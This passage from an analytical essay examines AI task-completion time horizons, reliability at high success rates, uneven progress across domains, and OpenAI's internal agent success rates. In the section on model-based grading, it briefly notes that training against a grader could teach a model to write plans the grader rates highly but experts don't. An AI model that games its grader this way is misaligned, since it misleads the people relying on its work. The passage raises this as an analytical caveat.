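| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

The fitted curve predicts lower success on short tasks and much higher success on long ones. Someone who can discard failed attempts would much prefer the model on the right, while someone who needs half-hour tasks done reliably would prefer the one in the middle.

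The curve is flatter partly because tasks of the same length differ in what they require. A model may almost always complete four-fifths of half-hour tasks but lack a skill needed for the rest. Its 80% success rate then reflects the missing skill rather than a risk of failure in each minute. Nguyen and Fithian found that models passed all or failed all of their attempts at a task 83% of the time, which supports this explanation. Mixing tasks with different failure rates always produces a flatter curve than a single constant rate would.

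Opus 4.5's numbers may also be a quirk of the curve fit. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum post about this result, puts the 50% horizon at 190 to 210 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 29. A commenter noted that, oddly, the post's reasoning implies the model's 50% horizon would have been lower if it had succeeded at 15-second tasks. Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Even with a 50% horizon of 200 minutes, the constant-failure model would predict an 80% horizon of 64 minutes, about twice the post's estimate.

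### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

At 99% success, the two curves give very different horizons for Opus 4.5. A constant failure rate implies a horizon of about 4 minutes. On METR's curve the horizon is only about 7 seconds, because 99% success means log-odds of 4.6, which the curve reaches 11.3 doublings below the 50% horizon.

The same calculation gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 40 seconds. Taken literally, these figures mean that Anthropic's newer model was much less dependable on trivial tasks than the older one, despite having five times its 50% horizon. More likely, the curve doesn't hold at 99%. Its slope comes mostly from tasks a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and small changes in the slope greatly change the 99% estimate.

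Measuring 99% reliability directly would take far more tasks than METR's suite contains. A model would have to pass 299 different tasks of about the same length, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks of all lengths. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite.

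The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them have a broken scoring program or unclear instructions, a perfect model scores 98% and has no 99% horizon. Benchmarks rarely meet that standard. MMLU and FrontierMath, for example, both contain faulty questions.

### Small gains per step

A flat-looking benchmark can hide large gains on long tasks. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the task, the number of steps it completes half the time is

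H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, about ten times as long. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, and most people would call the test saturated.

This is Ord's model with steps in place of minutes. When accuracy is high, the horizon H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For the horizon to double every 3.6 months, the error rate must halve every 3.6 months, which is hard to sustain year after year.

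Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by giving models both the plan and all the facts they needed. At each step, the model looked up some numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models completed more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Letting models reason before each answer fixed this, but making them larger did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps.

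The formula assumes that any error is fatal, so it underestimates how often an agent that checks its work will succeed. A model that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right and never corrects itself. Kwa and colleagues credited much of the growth in METR's horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If they are right, Marcus draws too sharp a contrast between a rising 50% horizon and improving reliability.

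### Compared with people

People aren't 99% reliable on these tasks either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, therefore drops fixed success rates and looks for the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. The testers get a success curve of their own, and the new horizon is the length at which the two curves cross:

t = 2^((αm − αh)/(βm − βh))

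The subscripts stand for model and human. In METR's data, the testers' success curve falls to 50% for 98-minute tasks and 22% for 16-hour tasks. GPT-5 is more reliable than the testers on short tasks, but its curve falls faster, and the two curves cross at about four and a half hours.

Measured this way, horizons for models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbola fitted the new series much better than an exponential. The hyperbola predicted that models would overtake the testers at every task length in September 2026.

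The measure broke down when METR published its result for Opus 4.5. The model's slope was 0.40 and the testers' was 0.38, so the formula divided by a number close to zero and returned 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the testers had succeeded on 50% of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the formula would have returned 36 minutes, slightly less than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the post, readers should not read much into the larger number.

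The human data can't support the measure. METR plays down its testers' success rates because it thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. A tester who gives up after three hours counts as unreliable, though an employee would usually come back the next morning and finish. With stronger hypothetical testers, the post's date of overtaking moves only to December 2026 or April 2027. But it moves so little because of the hyperbola, and the post concedes that the case for a hyperbola is sensitive to which models the fit includes. The doubling time of 1.9 months largely reflects two slopes getting closer together, and an employer can't use it to judge how quickly dependable work is growing.

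The underlying complaint is still fair. Extending the human testers' curve to month-long tasks gives them a success rate of about 3%, so it is strange to call an AI system subhuman for scoring below 50% on such tasks.

### Do agents behave the same way twice?

An average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same fifth of its tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The first is easier to use because its users learn which tasks not to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested for differences like this in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026.

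Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer service tasks in τ-bench. Earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

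For each task, their measure of consistency is

C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models often did as well as large ones or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but on GAIA they were barely better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed.

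This is the best evidence that reliability is a separate bottleneck, but it is weaker than it seems. The measures are meant to be independent of accuracy, so consistent failure counts as much as consistent success. A model that passes 10% of its runs on every task and one that passes 90% both have a consistency of 0.64, even though the second fails one-ninth as often, which is what most users mean by more reliable. The overall score also leaves out safety, where the newest models had far fewer violations, such as wrong charges and refunds, than earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide rare disasters.

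The result about wrong answers is harder to dismiss. A 90% success rate would be good enough for many jobs if the agent could detect its own failures and pass those cases to a person. Otherwise, someone has to check all its work.

### A delay or a separate bottleneck?

For software tasks that a program can score, the evidence fits a delay in reliability better than a separate bottleneck. The 80% horizon lagged in late 2025 and early 2026 but has risen about 16-fold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* listed OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Across those models, the 50% horizon stayed between 3.5 and 6.8 times the 80% horizon, with no obvious trend.

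*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how requiring a higher success rate changes forecasts. These are its average forecast dates for reaching a one-month horizon under three of its growth curves.

| Growth of ability | 50% success | 80%, average task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
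| Quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

Going from 50% to 80% success takes between three months and about two years. For 99%, we have only estimates from fitted curves. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is 6 doublings behind the 50% horizon. On METR's curve, it is almost 8 doublings behind with the older models' slope of 0.6, and more than 11 behind with Opus 4.5's slope of 0.4. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model that could do a week's work 99% of the time would arrive between 22 and 41 months after one that can do it half the time. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that is mid-2028 to early 2030.

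These dates assume a constant slope. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the 99% horizon loses 3.8 doublings, which cancels more than a year of progress at 50%. In the human comparison, OpenAI's models showed a weak trend towards flatter curves (p of about 0.04), and the first 2026 results appeared to continue it. If the curves keep flattening, Marcus will have been right that the 50% chart is a poor guide to dependable work.

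METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, so the delay for real work starts from a much lower success rate.

### What checking and retrying change

A model that fails half the time can still produce reliable results if someone can easily tell good attempts from bad ones. If attempts are independent and the check is perfect, seven tries will include at least one success 99% of the time. Stopping at the first success takes two tries on average.

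Breaking up the work helps even more. Suppose a model with a constant failure rate and a horizon of eight hours takes on an eight-hour job. It succeeds 50% of the time, or 75% with one retry. If the job divides into eight one-hour parts, each with its own test, every part succeeds 92% of the time on the first try and 99.3% with one retry. All eight then succeed 95% of the time, with no improvement in the model. Programmers have worked this way for decades, which is one reason coding agents became useful so early.

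However, repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent. Suppose a model with a 50% success rate always solves 40% of tasks, never solves another 40%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Retries help only with that last group, so they can't raise its success rate above 60%. This example is closer to the truth for METR's tasks than the calculation with seven tries, because most sets of attempts at a METR task either all succeed or all fail.

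The check also has a cost. If a person needs h hours to do a job and c hours to check the model's version, and redoes the job whenever it is wrong, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) · h

Delegating a task saves time only if checking the result takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the work. At 50% success, checking has to take less than half as long as doing the work. That is easy for a program with good tests but hard for a legal memo or a research plan, where the reviewer may have to retrace most of the analysis.

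Suppose a memo takes eight hours to write and six to check, and a person rewrites any that fail the check. Delegating the memo to a model with an 80% success rate saves 24 minutes on average. At 99% it saves just under two hours, because the check still takes six. The firm saves much more only if it trusts the model enough to stop checking, and then one memo in a hundred goes out wrong. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction. If nobody can predict which tenth of its tasks an agent will get wrong, they think it may still help a person but shouldn't work on its own.

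## Uneven progress across kinds of task

Programs with good tests are easier to check than legal memos, and this difference may also affect how fast AI improves at each. Nearly all the time horizons measured so far are for software tasks. If models started further back in some other kinds of work but improve at the same rate, their performance there will follow their performance in software after a fixed delay. If they improve more slowly in that work, the gap will widen every year, and the growth rate in software will be a poor guide to the rest.

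### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to benchmarks that have public scores and at least rough data on how long the tasks take people. It also covers Tesla's self-driving software, which makes a useful contrast with knowledge tasks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
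| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful value | no meaningful value |

On this evidence, computer use lagged behind but did not improve slowly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling. Some of the lag had little to do with reasoning. According to the paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failed examples. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the similar lag on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure.

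METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which gives some support to generalising from software. But the estimates are rough. For several benchmarks METR had only one overall score per model, so it couldn't fit a slope and assumed 0.6, the average on its own tasks. This shortcut overestimated growth when METR tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, because the true slope there is much steeper. Many of the human times are also informed guesses. For one mathematics contest, a researcher who had taken it four times estimated how a student should divide three hours among 15 questions.

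The choice of fields is a bigger problem. METR thinks people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Its sample also covers almost none of the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

METR's method did not work for video questions. METR had no timings of people answering them, so it used the length of the video, which hardly predicted success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

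Long videos might simply contain more irrelevant material, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments each answer depends on. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps, because a typical question concerns a few moments and a person with a video player can skip to them. Length might matter more in the test Marcus suggests, watching a two-hour film nobody has seen before and discussing the plot sensibly.

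### Sixty thousand ratings by experienced workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test of ordinary work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into 12,078 concrete examples and had five of 41 models answer each one. Workers with experience of the job then rated the more than 60,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 9.

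The models' answers received a rating of 7 or higher, meaning a manager would accept them without edits, 60% of the time. The models matched or beat an average worker 49.7% of the time and clearly beat one 27% of the time.

The raters also reported how long each task takes a person, mostly between one and ten hours. Task length had little effect on whether the models succeeded. The middle column of the table gives success rates from the fitted curve. The last column gives the rates from a curve with the same success rate at one hour but METR's typical slope of 0.6.

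| Human time | Mertens and colleagues' curve | Same start, METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 3% |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave and the flat pattern a rising tide. In a crashing wave, models go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding within a short time, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, success rates rise gradually at all task lengths together. Their data fit the rising tide much better, since newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones.

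Progress can be fast even when it is spread broadly across tasks. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the success rate will reach 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

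The survey's design may partly explain the flat curve. Each prompt contains all the information the model needs, while a person at work might spend most of those ten hours finding it. Models also had to answer in at most 700 words. Few tasks that take a week can be set out in a self-contained prompt and completed in a page or two of text.

Mertens and colleagues considered whether errors in the reported times had flattened their curve, but the errors would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks have fairly definite answers and much other work doesn't. Their results cast some doubt on this. For computer and mathematical occupations, the log-odds of success fall by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in human time, almost the same as the 0.27 for all jobs together. If definite answers made METR's curve steep, the fall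 should be clearly larger for computing.

### Similar doubling times can hide different rates of progress

By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That is even shorter than METR's 3.6 months for its new software suite, but it doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at office work. A doubling time also depends on the slope of the success curve:

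D = β/g

As before, β is how much the log-odds of success fall when the time a task takes a human doubles, and g is how much they rise each year on a task of fixed length. D is the doubling time in years.

The slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is about 0.08 per doubling. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, g is about 0.36 a year, which raises a success rate from 60% to 68% in a year. On METR's tasks, a slope of 0.6 per doubling and a doubling time of four months give a g of 1.8, which raises the rate from 60% to 90%. The odds of success therefore improve about five times as fast on METR's tasks, although the doubling times are similar. Even with Claude Opus 4.5's flatter slope of 0.4, they improve more than three times as fast.

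A nearly flat curve also produces implausible horizons. The pooled curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, so an average model from 2025 or earlier would have more than twice the horizon that METR found for GPT-6 Astra on software tasks in late 2026. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. METR's cross-domain study would have excluded such data because it drops benchmarks on which most models have a slope below 0.25.

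No single growth rate describes all knowledge tasks. The size of the differences between rates is less certain, because raters who sometimes reject good work and accept bad work would make both the slope and the yearly gain look smaller than they are.

### What a program can check

The usual explanation for uneven progress is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can score every attempt. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

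Epoch AI's study of acceleration fits this explanation. The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies deliberately targeted. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there didn't accelerate in the same way because recent training has not focused on this set-up. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

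A program can also grade WeirdML, so progress isn't always fast on tasks that are easy to check. Progress also depends on what companies choose to train on. Results vary even within software work. OpenAI's agents complete 79% of the company's tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run its models.

Tasks that are easy to check are also more likely to end up in benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which makes it easy to improve AI performance on them through reinforcement learning. Naam sees a selection bias towards well-defined tasks. If so, the charts mostly cover work on which AI improves unusually fast. METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmarks in the same field, but it doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

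### Tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included several tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America gives neither scores nor sample sizes for these tests, so the size of the gap is unclear from its account.

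Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs were useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. Verbal grades also have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

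*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose labels the researchers were confident about.

Other human researchers would agree with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With only 92 pairs, chance could shift the model's score by about ten points in either direction, so Fable 5 might be no better than a coin toss or might be close to the researchers' rate.

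In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that AI performance varied within a single job. The newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. A study's design can be judged by known standards, such as whether the comparison rules out other explanations, while it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

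Hall and Myers also mention a much more optimistic claim, that AI's "experimental research taste", or ability to direct its own research, has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. If this is right, poor judgment isn't a general weakness of AI models. The claim would still fit the reinforcement learning explanation, because many AI research experiments produce a measurable result within days.

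### Whether the gains spread

Instead of relying on mechanical checks, companies can have a second model grade a memo or research plan against written criteria, and use those grades as the training score. How well this works depends on the grader's accuracy. If we treat the agreement rates in Baig and colleagues' test as accuracy, graders with 77% accuracy need about seven independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time, while graders with 60% accuracy need about 67 votes.

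Collecting sixty-seven votes from a model is practical, but the votes wouldn't be independent. Copies of the same model share blind spots, so adding votes doesn't remove the errors they cause. Training against such a grader could also teach a model to write plans that the grader rates highly and experts don't. Model-based grading should work best where judging an answer is much easier than producing it, and the results on research proposals suggest that models still find them hard to judge.

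Skills may also transfer. A model that has learned in mathematics to notice a mistake and try another approach might do the same in a market analysis. The survey by Mertens and colleagues offers some support, because newer models improved by similar amounts across most groups of occupations while companies were expanding reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The models also had a lower success rate in computer and mathematical occupations (55.6%) than in office and administrative support (63.9%), although the computing tasks took people about six times as long on average.

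Better pretraining could also have produced these broad gains. The survey doesn't separate its effect from that of transfer, so transfer is plausible but not established.

Composite indexes are weaker evidence than they seem. Models that do well on one benchmark in the Epoch Capabilities Index tend to do well on the others, but the index leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It can show that a model good at algebra tends to be good at answering science questions, but it provides much less evidence about whether the same model can choose a research question or advise a client.

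### The software around the model

A low score can also come from the harness, or scaffold, that connects a model to its task. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information the model has in view during a game.

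Someone who saw only the lower score might think AI is weak at discovering unknown rules, while someone who saw only the higher one would call the test solved. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. This is the right score for comparing models because the standard harness is the same for every company. The higher score may be more relevant to a firm deciding what it can do with Astra, provided the features that produced it also help with the firm's own work.

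Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably came from harnesses, code interpreters and verification tools rather than from scaling up models. He therefore doubts that more spending on scale will continue the trends indefinitely. His warning about the cause is fair, but users benefit either way. Better software can close a gap that would otherwise take several doublings of model ability. Such a gain may not be repeatable, because a harness that raises a score from 62.7% to 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

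### When the weakest skill decides

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the variation between fields as one reason an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs need several skills, and a model that lacks one of them can't take over the whole job.

Suppose a 40-hour project requires writing code, operating the firm's software and deciding what to do next. The table gives invented horizons, in hours, for each skill.

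| Skill | Doubling time | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 months | 40 | 320 | 2,560 | 20,480 |
| Operating the firm's software | 4 months | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Deciding what to do next | 12 months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | | 14 | 110 | 876 | 7,000 |

The average grows almost exactly eightfold a year and passes 40 hours after about six months. But it takes more than five years for the model's horizon for deciding what to do next to reach 40 hours, and the model can't take over the project until then. If that skill also doubled every four months, the wait would be 21 months. We can use the software trend to estimate the delay when a skill is behind but improving at the same rate, but the trend can be almost irrelevant when the skill improves more slowly.

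METR wrote in 2025 that the date and speed of automation would probably depend on the last skills to be automated. Computer use was the only short-horizon field in its study, so METR couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. A forecast for a whole job therefore needs separate growth rates for the job's hardest parts, which often nobody has measured.

Jobs with no particular weak spot have a similar problem, because each additional task is another chance to fail. At the 60% success rate in Mertens and colleagues' survey, a model would complete a job of ten independent tasks without any edits only 0.6% of the time. At their projected rates for 2030, 88% to 97% per task, that would rise to between 28% and 74%. A person would have to find and fix the failures in the rest. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to be reorganised rather than disappear, with AI doing the tasks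 it is good at and people keeping the others.

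## From test results to work done in firms

Most work inside companies has no program to score it, and until September 2026 outsiders could not see how often AI agents succeeded at it. OpenAI then published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents, and Google followed with data from a single point in time. AI companies are close to the best case for these tools, because their staff know the tools well and much of their work is code. Even so, the figures are far below what the time horizons suggest.

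### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's data come from ordinary working sessions. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI system, an "agentic classifier", to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

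A success in that report could include human help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The November report uses an updated method and counts what agents finished with nobody stepping in, so the two sets of figures don't form one series. The November method gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
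| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary a lot with the kind of work. In the next table, the figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian outlet iXBT, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
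| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The highest and lowest of these rates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

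This spread makes the rise since March hard to interpret. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grows from 10% to 50% of the delegated tasks, the average success rate rises from 30% to 52% with no change in the agents. That increase is about as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

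The success rate could also understate improvement if researchers try harder tasks as the agents improve. In September OpenAI said its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work over time.

The grading also has two problems that would make the agents look better than they are. Sessions with an unclear outcome drop out of the data, and the work in them was probably hard to judge. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier may miss those mistakes.

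### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Ramez Naam thinks these data show that the famous charts are wrong about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares agents' 80% horizons at work with those implied by the ECI. At OpenAI, the horizon at work is about 16 minutes, while the ECI implies roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. At Google, it is about nine minutes, while the ECI implies roughly six hours, 41 times as long. He adds that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

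The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Some tasks fail because the researcher's request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke, so Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

An 80% threshold is very sensitive to such failures, though. If nobody could solve 10% of the tasks, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a success curve as flat as the one OpenAI's October rates imply, that would understate the horizon by a factor of almost three. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. METR checks its tasks in advance, so this affects its horizons much less.

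The two sets of hours may also count different people's time. On METR's internal coding jobs, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Naam expects a gap of up to tenfold from this problem, which leaves a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI unexplained. That is 1.7 doublings, or about six months at METR's current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. But we don't know whether OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows the code.

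Naam's argument from the trend is better. Exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, but only if the real-world horizon keeps doubling. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR extrapolations or AI 2027 predicted. Google has published data for only one period, so we can't use it to confirm or contradict this finding.

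### Fast growth and a short horizon in the same data

The four success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. OpenAI doesn't publish the following calculation, which depends heavily on the mix of tasks staying the same.

The log-odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. To convert this gain into doublings of task length, we divide it by the slope of the success curve per doubling. The two bands are one doubling apart, so the slope is the difference between their log-odds, which was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October.

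1.05 / 0.69 ≈ 1.5 doublings

1.05 / 0.46 ≈ 2.3 doublings

Over seven months, that is one doubling every 3.1 to 4.6 months, about METR's pace. The same calculation for the longer tasks gives 1.9 to 2.8 doublings. On this reading, agents improved about as fast on OpenAI's messy internal work as on METR's tidy tasks.

The result changes if we look at horizons at a fixed success rate, because the curve became flatter. For the next table, we treat each band as a single length at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw a line through the two points.

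| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about once every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data and this calculation did not. The calculation also extends the line well below two hours, a range the four numbers don't cover. But it shows how both sides can be right about the same company. Agents became much better at long tasks, but because the curve is flat, they can still reliably complete only very short ones.

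Benchmarks showed a similar pattern in late 2025, when the 80% horizon lagged before Claude Mythos Preview closed most of the gap. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's curve will steepen again. If it doesn't, a firm that needs dependable work will see little of the growth on METR's chart.

A change in the mix of tasks could easily alter these results. If a third of the gain in log-odds came from better choices about what to delegate, agents improved by only 1.0 to 1.5 doublings, or one doubling every 4.6 to 6.9 months. If researchers moved to harder tasks, the true pace was faster than calculated.

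The gap to the benchmarks is smaller at 50% success than at 80%. METR's update put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is 18 times OpenAI's two and a quarter hours. A ratio of 18 is at the top of the range METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times, so the whole gap could conceivably come from whose time is measured. More likely, that explains a large part of the gap, and the rest comes from the kind of unrealistic tasks that Witkin criticizes.

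### What agents are worth to researchers

OpenAI's researchers are using agents far more than before. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. That rose to $1,500 by September and $2,400 by October. The top tenth of users used at least $23,000 a day. Part of the increase comes from a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work, according to EconoTimes.

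Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents' running time has also risen, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, about eleven times as much as in May. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that running time measures activity and is weak evidence of the quality of the results.

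A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation gives a better idea of how much coding agents are worth. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents gets as much done as a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If output is proportional to computing power, the second answer implies a factor of 1.4.

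Both figures are rough, because the trade was hypothetical and teams don't produce in proportion to their size. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, the factor of 1.7 would shrink to 1.3. Still, both figures are far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls.

The effect on OpenAI's models is hard to see so far. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data since late 2024. TechRadar warns that the two use different benchmarks. The OpenAI figure is also an average over more than a year, most of it before agent use grew rapidly, so it may not show a recent acceleration like the one METR reported at Anthropic.

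People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited humans with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models. AI's contribution to ideas therefore grew in pretraining, but the evidence comes from a handful of interviews.

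### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's data cover one unusual employer, but GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers many more kinds of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

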